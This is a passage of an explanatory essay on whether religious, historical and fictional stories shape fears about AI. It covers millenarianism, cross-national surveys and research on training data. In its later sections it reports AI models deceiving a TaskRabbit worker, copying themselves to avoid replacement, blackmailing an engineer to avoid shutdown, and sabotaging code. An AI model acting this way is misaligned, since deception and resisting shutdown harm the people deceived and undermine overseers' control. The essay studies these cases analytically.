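Some of Andreessen's insertions fit. He puts "AI risk doomers" after "group or movement" and the arrival of AI after "fundamental transformation of society". But plenty of people who aren't afraid of AI, including Andreessen, also expect it to transform society. For the changed world that follows, he lists utopia, dystopia or the end of the world, though the last would leave no society.

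The fit is worse for the dramatic events that millenarians expect to change the world. Andreessen's examples are bans on AI, airstrikes on data centres and nuclear strikes, but these are meant to stop the change. He had earlier linked to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. In March 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for an international ban that governments would enforce by airstrike if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war. Many people who worry about AI ask for far less, such as safety tests.

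In the next part of the definition, a devout group either brings about the change or survives it. Andreessen inserts nothing here, and it is hard to see what he could have. People who expect AI to kill everyone expect to die too, unlike the Panaceans, who expected to live forever.

Andreessen labels the coming disaster "AI apocalypse, or its prevention", which covers both a disaster and its absence. He pairs "AI bans" with the purified new world, but a ban would only keep the present world going. He says the believers' reward is to be "acknowledged to have been correct all along", but an extinction would leave nobody to acknowledge them, and if a ban worked, nobody could be sure they had been right.

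The comparison works better for people who expect AI to bring either extinction or paradise. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuers are the researchers who get superintelligent machines to share human values. Thelot combines the beliefs of rival groups, taking the prophecy from optimists and the threat from pessimists, but some people do believe both.

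Thelot concludes that the likeness makes the warnings less important for policy. That depends on whether a religious origin counts against a belief, which is a separate question. The six stages are also broad enough to fit real dangers. Thelot's examples of a rescue include scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, and asteroids do sometimes hit the Earth.

### Waiting for the end

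The sociologist James Hughes thinks that millenarian habits of thought can distort people's responses to real dangers. He wrote *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008) for readers who took such dangers seriously, since the essay appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008).

Hughes takes his main types from Christian theology:

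- *Premillennialists* expect disasters first. Then Christ returns and begins a thousand years of peace.
- *Postmillennialists* expect people to build the good society themselves, and Christ to return at the end of it.
- *Amillennialists* read the thousand years as a symbol and don't expect a future golden age on Earth.

Hughes also discusses messianism, in which people wait for a rescuer, and separates movements that expect utopia from those that expect catastrophe. Secular movements can follow the same patterns. He gives revolutionary socialism and fascism as examples, with science or the nation in place of prophecy.

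Hughes argues that each type has its own biases, which lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, or to become fatalistic about them. For example, someone who thinks disaster must come before the good times may see no point in preventing it, and someone who is sure of progress may dismiss a real danger. Andreessen is closest to the postmillennialists. He opens his essay with "the good news" that AI may save the world, promises every child a tutor with a machine version of "infinite love", and imagines the economy spiralling up to a "material utopia". Hughes wants optimists and pessimists alike to notice these biases so that they can judge the risks more soberly.

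A study of apocalyptic beliefs by the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues offers some evidence on fatalism. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that such beliefs predicted whether people wanted to prevent global threats, including AI, or ignore them. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought divine forces control the end of the world were less likely to support preventive measures. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that at least one common religious form of apocalyptic belief makes people ask for less protection, contrary to Andreessen's picture of believers demanding drastic action.

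The anthropologist Beth Singler studied hopeful and despairing groups directly. Geraci and Robinson summarise her as arguing that anxiety underlies both attitudes. She attended a two-day conference in Britain, where about 60 people discussed using technology to end suffering and death. When she suggested that their search for "the good" sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

Singler's example of despair comes from LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. In 2010, a member called Roko argued that a future AI might punish everyone who had known it could exist but hadn't helped build it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had caused some readers psychological damage. Other members said they had come across the same idea in Sunday school.

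In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84 percent of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30 percent came from families without religion. So many members could have picked up the pattern at home and kept it after they stopped believing. But the same would be true of almost any group of unbelievers in a mostly Christian country. Roko's imagined AI also differs from most machines in rebellion stories because it rewards and punishes people according to their loyalty, like a god.

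### Runaway servants

None of these religious accounts explains why the machine so often starts as a servant. Plato and Aristotle already connected self-moving objects with slaves. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that the statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus run away unless they are tied down, and that an untied one is worth as little as a runaway slave. Aristotle called a slave a living tool, and wrote in the *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

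At least one powerful reader also used Shelley's creature to picture a slave revolt. In 1824, six years after *Frankenstein* came out, the British foreign secretary George Canning argued in Parliament against freeing slaves in the West Indies at once. He said that doing so would be like creating the being in a recent romance, which had a man's strength but no understanding of right and wrong.

Karel Čapek named the robots in *R.U.R.* after forced labour. He wrote the play three years after the Russian Revolution, and his robots print a leaflet that addresses the robots of the world and declares humanity their enemy, much as communists called on the workers of the world to unite. So the audience could see the robots as factory workers as easily as slaves.

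Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted the contents into four pairs, each with a hope and a matching fear. In one pair, people hope AI will give them power over others and fear it will turn against them. A blog post on Dihal's later work, *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*, describes the contradiction in treating intelligent machines as slaves. People imagine them as tools, and so as less than human, but also as more capable than their owners, which would give those owners good reason to worry.

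Unlike a general wariness of new things, this reading explains the motive for revenge. It even suits some older stories from outside Europe, since the Maya grinding stones and the Japanese household tools both complain of being overworked or thrown away. It doesn't suit the sorcerer's pestle, which obeys too well, or the AI in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thelot retells. That AI has no grievance and uses up the Earth's resources because somebody told it to make paperclips.

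Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, criticises Geraci for examining religion but not race, and so, as Geraci and Robinson put the objection, missing the history and politics of race and colonialism. The religious and slave-revolt readings can be combined, since many slaveholders were Christians who feared both revolt and judgement. But slavery and forced labour existed on most continents, so the slave-revolt reading gives little reason to expect the fear of technology turning on its makers only in the West.

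*Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) takes a looser approach and treats AI as a monster, applying seven theses about monsters by the literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen. According to these theses, monsters come from particular cultures and embody their fears and desires, and people who fear a monster are afraid of something in themselves. On this view, people who fear a biased algorithm are uneasy about their own prejudices. The idea is suggestive, but it is hard to imagine a finding that would count against it, because AI can be said to embody a country's anxieties if the country fears AI and its hopes if the country welcomes it.

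### Is Japan different?

Japan is the usual contrast. In Shinto, the native Japanese tradition, sacred power can be present in trees, rocks and man-made things. Geraci describes Shinto priests performing rituals, and workers bringing flowers, when factories introduced their first industrial robots. In 1928, the biologist Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for celebrations of the emperor's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some visitors prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become Buddhas, but he has also said that no one can be sure a robot will ever be conscious.

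These examples show that some Japanese people have treated robots as sacred or friendly, but they don't show how most people feel. Mori also proposed in 1970 that robots become unsettling when they look almost, but not quite, human. The household tools that ate people in the medieval Japanese tale had souls too, so people who believe that objects have spirits can imagine angry ones as well as kind ones.

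Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, claims more broadly that many non-Western traditions don't treat the arrival of a powerful new being as a threat to existence. One example is the Dajjal, whom Muslims expect as part of a moral trial under God's control. But the Dajjal is a deceiver who leads people astray before the end of the world, so a believer has good reason to dread him. Younas also mentions the dinosaurs, which came and went without a "moral apocalypse". The paper interprets traditions but doesn't measure what people in them think about AI.

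An article in Asia Times suggests a more recent cause for Western anxiety: science fiction from the 1980s, which it says did much to spread the image of a machine that conspires against its creators. If so, films may matter more than scripture. But Japanese audiences saw *Terminator* too, and Japanese writers and artists have created their own stories about killer machines.

Researchers who compared the countries directly didn't consistently find the expected contrast. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) asked 467 people from seven countries to rate 14 negative statements about robots, including "I feel that in the future society will be dominated by robots." Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the participants came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's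 robot dog, and the rest from universities, so they don't represent their countries.

In *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009), Karl MacDorman and two colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university using timed sorting tasks. The tasks measure how readily people associate one thing with another, so it is harder for people to give the answer they think they should. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

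Other studies did find a difference. Tatsuya Nomura and two colleagues reported in 2015 that British people felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people did. When Noah Castelo and Miklos Sarvary (2022) made a robot seem more human in looks and mind, Americans became less comfortable with it, but Japanese participants didn't. The Japanese participants also credited the robots with more of a mind and soul, as Geraci's account of Shinto would predict. But someone can be uncomfortable with a lifelike robot without expecting it to rebel.

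### Larger surveys

The 2019 World Risk Poll, funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked more than 150,000 people in 142 countries whether machines or robots that can think and make decisions would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 49 percent chose harm. The figure was 47 percent in North America and 43 percent in Europe, but only 11 percent in East Asia.

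A Christian inheritance would produce this sort of pattern. However, China has most of East Asia's people, and in 2019 Chinese state media presented AI as a source of national strength. The question also didn't mention rebellion, so people may have been thinking of harm from unemployment or surveillance.

In a 25-country survey published in October 2025, the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned, 16 percent more excited, and 42 percent felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were mainly concerned. It was lowest in South Korea, at 16 percent.

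The five most worried countries are all historically Christian, but so are roughly 18 of the 25 surveyed. Five countries picked at random from the survey would all be historically Christian about 16 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the worry comes from Christianity. South Korea doesn't fit that explanation well either. More than a quarter of South Koreans are Christian, compared with about 1 percent of Japanese, yet a smaller share of South Koreans were mainly concerned.

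Surveys can make the Japanese look either at ease with AI or wary of it, depending on the question. In a 31-country survey by the polling company Ipsos in 2023, fewer than a quarter of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In a 17-country study from the University of Queensland and KPMG the same year, fewer than a quarter of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI, and only Finland had a lower share.

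This may be partly because Japanese respondents tend to choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do, as Chuansheng Chen and two colleagues found among school students in 1995. That habit would make both nervousness and trust look low.

### Income, government and experience

People in richer countries tend to be more sceptical about AI. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, nearly three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with about two in five in advanced ones. People in fast-growing economies may have recently seen new technology improve their lives, while people in rich ones may think more about what they could lose. Income can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilians worry about AI roughly as much as Americans do.

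Trust in government may also matter. In Pew's survey, 89 percent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 22 percent of Greeks did, and Greeks were much more worried about the technology. Greeks who doubt their government's competence could worry about AI without being influenced by the Book of Revelation.

In Bartneck's study, people who had interacted with an Aibo were more positive about robots, but owning one made no further difference. People who like robots are also more likely to seek them out, so the experience may not have changed their minds. Japan has another reason to welcome robots because its workforce is shrinking, and a robot there is less likely to take somebody's job.

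People in countries with much the same religious heritage and similar incomes can have similar expectations of catastrophe. Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Overall, 24 percent put the chance of humanity being wiped out within a century at 50 percent or more, and over a third agreed that the world faces a final conflict between good and evil. The answers were fairly similar in all four countries, although Americans are considerably more religious than the others.

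Comparing people within one country avoids many of these problems, because they share a government and an economy. Nomura's study of Britain and Japan also measured people's religious commitment, and found no correlation with their acceptance of humanoid robots. The stories could still have religious origins, since people can learn an apocalyptic plot from films without going to church. If the plot reaches believers and unbelievers alike, as other popular stories do, surveys of religious commitment could not detect its influence.

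## Do the stories distort judgement about artificial intelligence?

Most people have probably seen a film in which a machine tries to wipe out humanity. Such films could make a robot uprising seem likelier than it is, or make any warning about AI sound like fiction. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas. Since 2025 they have also tested whether AI systems pick up bad behaviour from what people write about AI.

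### Why a good plot is an unlikely event

Each detail a writer adds makes a story easier to picture and less likely to come true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance of AI causing a disaster that kills a million people in the next 50 years. Suppose also that 30 percent of such disasters would start with a military computer, that the computer would attack on purpose in 20 percent of those, and that survivors would organise and fight back in half of the deliberate attacks. The chance of the whole plot is

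0.02 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0006,

or 0.06 percent. That is about a thirtieth of the chance of the disaster alone. But the plot explains who did it and why, so it may well sound more convincing.

People who judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone commit the *conjunction fallacy*. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found it among professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, although the longer story can't be more likely than the break it ends with. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could have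 taken the shorter one to mean a break without an invasion.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom described a related error, which he called good-story bias. He argued that if films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. He asked readers when they had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and nobody to take its place. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would not be entertaining to watch.

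To correct for the bias, Bostrom suggested believing a little less in the dramatic dangers and a little more in the boring ones. He thought this might well raise a person's estimate of the total risk. For example, someone who had put a robot war at 3 percent and a quiet extinction at 1 percent might change these to 1 and 5 percent, which would raise her total from 4 to 6 percent. But Bostrom had no measurements of the bias, and he described the research on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous.

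Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when advanced AI came up, people mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. He argued that they talked as if the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films had happened on another planet and the only question was whether it would happen here, even though they didn't take the films for prophecy.

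Yudkowsky caught himself doing the same. During a discussion of brain implants, somebody pointed out that a character with implants in a Vernor Vinge novel didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional man.

He also pointed out that storytellers can't express uncertainty. In his parody of a story that tries, the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent. A real author has to choose one. A plot that depends on 20 independent choices, each with two equally likely outcomes, is one of about a million possible plots. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has singled out one such plot without first finding a reason to.

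The same caution applies to people who warn about AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes the arrival of superhuman AI month by month and names the systems involved, and readers may find it persuasive partly because it is so specific. Yudkowsky's alternative to marching robots, a superintelligence that wins by "snapping nanotechnological fingers", is also vivid. A story can still draw attention to a neglected possibility, as *WarGames* did for Reagan, but he then had a general find out whether it could really happen.

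### Fear and dismissal

Films about machines usually add malice, because a plot needs a villain. A real system could do great harm without malice, by carrying on with a badly described task or by failing at a job people wrongly trusted it with. Viewers who have learned to look for malice may therefore misjudge which machines are dangerous. Andreessen's assurance that AI is not alive and has no goals addresses the threat in *Terminator* better than the one in the story of the sorcerer's pestle, which flooded a house without having any goals.

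Fiction can also lead people to dismiss a danger. H. G. Wells complained in an essay on human extinction, reprinted in 1897, that reviewers would call the idea impossible if a novelist used it. People who answer a warning about AI by saying it sounds like science fiction make a similar mistake. Screenwriters look for dangers that will hold an audience, and some of those are real. The film *Contagion* showed a new virus spreading from bats around the world nine years before Covid-19, and anyone who had dismissed pandemics as film plots would have been wrong.

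People may pay less attention to a danger that resembles no film. For example, companies and governments might gradually hand so many decisions to software that nobody could take them back. This would involve no attack by machines and no hero switching them off, so a person who judges AI by films might not recognise the danger.

### Harms without a villain

Some psychologists and philosophers think people would neglect such dangers even if nobody had ever made a film about robots. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued in a 2006 newspaper article that human brains evolved to respond to threats that are deliberate, offend moral feelings, are happening now, or arrive suddenly. He argued that climate change fits none of these descriptions well, so it alarms people less than terrorism does. Unlike a killer robot, which fits all four, a slow loss of control over software may fit none.

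The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that compassion also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, which he calls psychic numbing. In a famous 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people who had just earned five dollars could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. But Maximilian Maier and two colleagues repeated the study with about a thousand people in 2023 and found no support for the effect. The general claim may still be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

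The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, where people could harm only a few neighbours at a time. In their view, people therefore care most about those close to them and about the near future, and their sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Since a few people can now harm millions, they proposed research into improving moral motivation, including by biomedical means. Their account of how morality evolved is plausible but hard to test, as is the evolutionary account of rebellion stories.

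In experiments published in 2019, with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, or between 80 percent dead and extinction.

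Fewer than one person in four chose the second difference, the answer that treats extinction as uniquely bad. The share rose to just under half when the question was about zebras instead of humans, and also when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. A large majority found extinction uniquely bad when told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and don't think much about the generations that would never exist.

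This isn't clearly a mistake. The first difference contains four times as many deaths as the second, and a person can reasonably think deaths matter more than missing generations. Participants also agreed that extinction needs to be prevented. But the result does suggest that films showing a massacre will lead people to think about the deaths rather than the missing generations.

### The robot that hired a human

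In autumn 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a story on American television about GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI (a program that learns to continue text from an enormous amount of writing). He said testers had given GPT-4 some CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and pictures that websites use to keep out robots. In his account, GPT-4 couldn't solve them, so it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker believed it. One of the presenters called the example terrifying.

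Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compared this version with the testers' records. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, had run the test on an early version of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In the prompt, ARC told the model to hire a human to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. ARC also told the model there that it already had a TaskRabbit account. The testers gave the model a credit card and a false name, Mary Brown, and dealt with the TaskRabbit site on its behalf.

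The researchers also helped the model when it got stuck. According to the Alignment Research Center's record, the model tried to log in to the new 2Captcha account and met another CAPTCHA. It proposed handing the puzzle to a copy of itself. A researcher deleted this proposal and wrote a replacement on the model's behalf, saying that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but its TaskRabbit worker could. The model continued from there. So the model was following instructions in the part of the story that sounds most cunning, the idea of hiring a human.

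Unlike the plan, which came from the testers, the lie came from the model. ARC had the model write out its reasoning before it acted, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. Boing Boing (2023) described this step correctly at the time, but Futurism wrongly reported that the testers had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot. Harari made the opposite mistake by crediting the model with the testers' plan.

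The Quanta Magazine essay explains the lie by pointing out that many blind people have written online about their trouble with CAPTCHAs, which makes poor eyesight a statistically likely excuse for somebody called Mary Brown. That may be how the model produced the excuse, but the worker was still deceived. The essay's complaint about OpenAI's official description of the model is stronger. That description left out the prompt and the help, and Harari's version closely follows it. The essay suggests that a company may gain from making its product sound frightening. Its writer couldn't ask Harari about this because she couldn't get past the CAPTCHA on his website's contact form.

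The essay also examines a claim by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In a lecture in July 2025, he described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, and he concluded that the chatbot really didn't want to be shut down. In transcripts from a group called Apollo Research, the testers told the model that it must achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. They also gave it a company email that explained how it might copy itself.

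Hinton answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent with a goal will see, without being told, that it has to survive to reach that goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people don't behave like this, since somebody you send for coffee doesn't first make sure that nobody can stop them. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further and argued that only a system that has to keep itself in existence, as a living cell does, can care about surviving. They disagree about motive, but a system could do damage without one. Mitchell says in the essay that an AI with access to somebody's bank account could do catastrophic harm even if it were only playing a role.

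So the essay's conclusion is less comforting than it sounds. According to the essay, there's no need to fear an AI that develops a will to live and destroys people to avoid shutdown "unless, of course, we tell them to", but anyone can type such an instruction. The incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 have to be judged on their own records. *Quanta* corrected the essay in April 2026 because the first version had misdescribed how the testers guided GPT-4, and the corrected text still attributes ARC's instructions to OpenAI in one place.

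### What experiments on readers have found

In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether films affect political opinion. They surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and reminded some respondents of science fiction first. People who had seen a larger number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. The effect of the reminder depended on how much of this fiction a person already knew.

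The study tested the reminder experimentally, but the link between watching films and opposing armed robots is only a correlation. People who already dislike the idea of armed robots may enjoy films that fit their view. Even if the films did cause the opposition, that wouldn't show that they distorted people's judgement, since many lawyers and soldiers oppose such weapons for reasons unrelated to films.

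Critics also often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms such as bias, or praised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

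This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that one fear pushes another out of a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliament has limited time for debate and a newspaper has limited space on its front page, while a person answering a survey can worry about any number of things. The experiments also surveyed people shortly after they had read a few headlines, and decades of films might affect them differently.

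### What reaches the people who make laws

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that stories about AI narrow the choices that governments consider. They use the term *sociotechnical imaginary* for a vision of the future that a group shares and promotes and that depends on science or technology. They compared three texts: a warning of extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded; Andreessen's manifesto; and a statement of principles from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. In their reading, all three treat the future of AI as more or less fixed, and so push policy towards extremes such as central control or no regulation.

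The paper examines one text for each camp and has no data on legislation, so it can show what the stories recommend but not whether any government followed them. The charge of fatalism also fits MIRI poorly, because MIRI calls for an international agreement to halt or strictly control the most advanced AI, which would be pointless if the future were fixed. The paper's reading of Andreessen is more useful. It notes that his manifesto links people who urge caution with *Frankenstein* and *Terminator*, which makes concerns about safety or inequality look like an old superstition. Rebellion stories can therefore be used in policy arguments to discredit warnings as well as to spread them.

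Researchers sometimes make their results vivid on purpose. In 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which AI models, placed in an invented company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" and that the results had to be visceral enough to affect people who had never considered the risk (quoted in Willison, 2026). That doesn't make the results false, but a minister who hears about the blackmail and not the invented company is in the same position as Harari's audience.

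### Stories that machines read

Language models learn from text that includes decades of fiction and argument about dangerous AI. If the models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, the stories could help bring about the behaviour they describe. In a 2025 essay, the researcher Alex Turner called this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. In January of that year, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic had trained models on invented documents that described an AI as cheating on its tasks. The models then cheated more, even though the documents contained no examples to copy. Further training, similar to that used for commercial models, removed the worst cheating.

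Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test so far in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000 from the film *2001*, filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the harmful one. They had written the invented documents to match only some of the dilemmas.

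| Text about AI in training | Harmful choices, matching dilemmas | Harmful choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra hostile text made the model only slightly worse, and only on dilemmas that the text covered. The filtered model is better evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed news, technical papers and safety research along with the science fiction, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the stories.

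Developers normally follow this first stage with *post-training*, in which they teach a model to be a helpful assistant. Afterwards, the model trained on extra hostile text throughout the first stage behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the model already has a clear picture of it. When they added the hostile text only late in the first stage, some of the damage lasted. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made harmful choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model under the same instructions.

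These models were far weaker than current commercial ones, the team trained each version only once, and the test had the models choose between two written answers rather than act. Still, the results give little support for asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI. Adding good examples did much more than removing bad ones, and many of the good examples described an AI that considers the harmful action before rejecting it.

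Anthropic has blamed stories for Claude's blackmail attempts in its own tests. *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes a post in which the company said it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner's (2026) Euronews headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, leaves out that qualification.

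*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the post, supports a narrower claim. It proposes that Anthropic's model Claude, whose safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. The paper says Claude "most likely" learned this from science fiction. As evidence, it reports that the model behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training models on new stories about admirable AI reduced the bad behaviour, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In the largest version, which combined stories with documents about Claude's intended character, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

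But the success of a remedy doesn't show what caused the problem. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Kutasov and colleagues got an even larger improvement from a small set of chats that contained no stories about AI, in which the model advises a person with an ethical problem. To test the explanation properly, they would have to train a large model on everything except the hostile science fiction and see whether it still blackmails anyone.

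Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that one earlier model resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials of one test, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test. The company says its methods can't yet rule out catastrophic behaviour in other situations. In July 2026, its *Alignment Science Blog* announced case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and helped with fraud.

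A model may also learn harmful behaviour from stories that aren't about machines. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of chats with a simulated user who turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of the rude chats.

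When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model also mostly picked up the habit of the helpful ones, who were more like itself. If the same is true of fiction in general, a polite assistant is less likely to pick up bad behaviour from the Terminator than from a loyal servant who turns on an abusive master, like the grinding stones of the *Popol Vuh*. But the researchers trained their model only on these stories at that stage, whereas the *Popol Vuh* is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data, and nobody has measured its effect.

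## Does explaining a fear show that it is unfounded?

Films, religion and old habits of mind may all have helped make people afraid of AI, though nobody has measured how much. But even if everyone who fears AI got that fear from *Terminator*, AI could still be dangerous, just as children can drown in a pond even if their parents made up a monster to keep them away from it.

People who reject a belief only because of where it came from commit the *genetic fallacy* ("genetic" here refers to origins). The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) gives an example in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. Karl Marx suffered from an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing, and some have suggested that his views on alienation (roughly, the estrangement of workers from their work) came from it. Kahane answers that even if this is right, it casts no doubt on what Marx claimed, and Marx's critics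 still have to find flaws in the reasons he gave.

Kahane also complains that writers in parts of the humanities and social sciences tend to propose a surprising cause for a view, start treating the proposal as an established fact, and then conclude that they have discredited the view. Andreessen does something similar within a paragraph, moving from a "presumed" purpose of the myths to the advice that people needn't react as their ancestors did.

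People who trust a warning only because it is ancient make the same mistake in the other direction. Doctors bled patients for some two thousand years, but the long history of the practice did not make it effective.

### When the cause matters

Still, learning where a belief came from is sometimes a good reason to give it up. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that her belief came entirely from such a pill should stop relying on it until she has looked the battle up. The belief happens to be true, but the pill would have given it to her even if Napoleon had won.

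This is a *debunking argument*, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Kahane sets out the general form:

1. *Causal premise:* a certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. *Epistemic premise:* that process doesn't track the truth.
3. *Conclusion:* the person's belief is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth if it tends to produce a belief when the belief is true and not when it is false, much as a working thermometer tracks the temperature. Philosophers mostly use evolutionary versions of the argument against moral beliefs, but Kahane points out that the same form of argument is familiar on other subjects. It can therefore also be used against beliefs about machines.

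Its conclusion is easy to overstate. The woman who took the pill no longer has a reason to think that Napoleon lost, but that doesn't give her a reason to think that he won.

The causal premise also has to give all, or nearly all, of the explanation for the belief. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes this point about ethics. If people sometimes hold a moral belief because they recognised good reasons for it, an account that omits those reasons is incomplete, just as it would be for a belief reached through competent mathematics. Evolution may explain why people can count, but a full explanation of why an accountant believes that a column of figures comes to 412 has to include the fact that she added it up.

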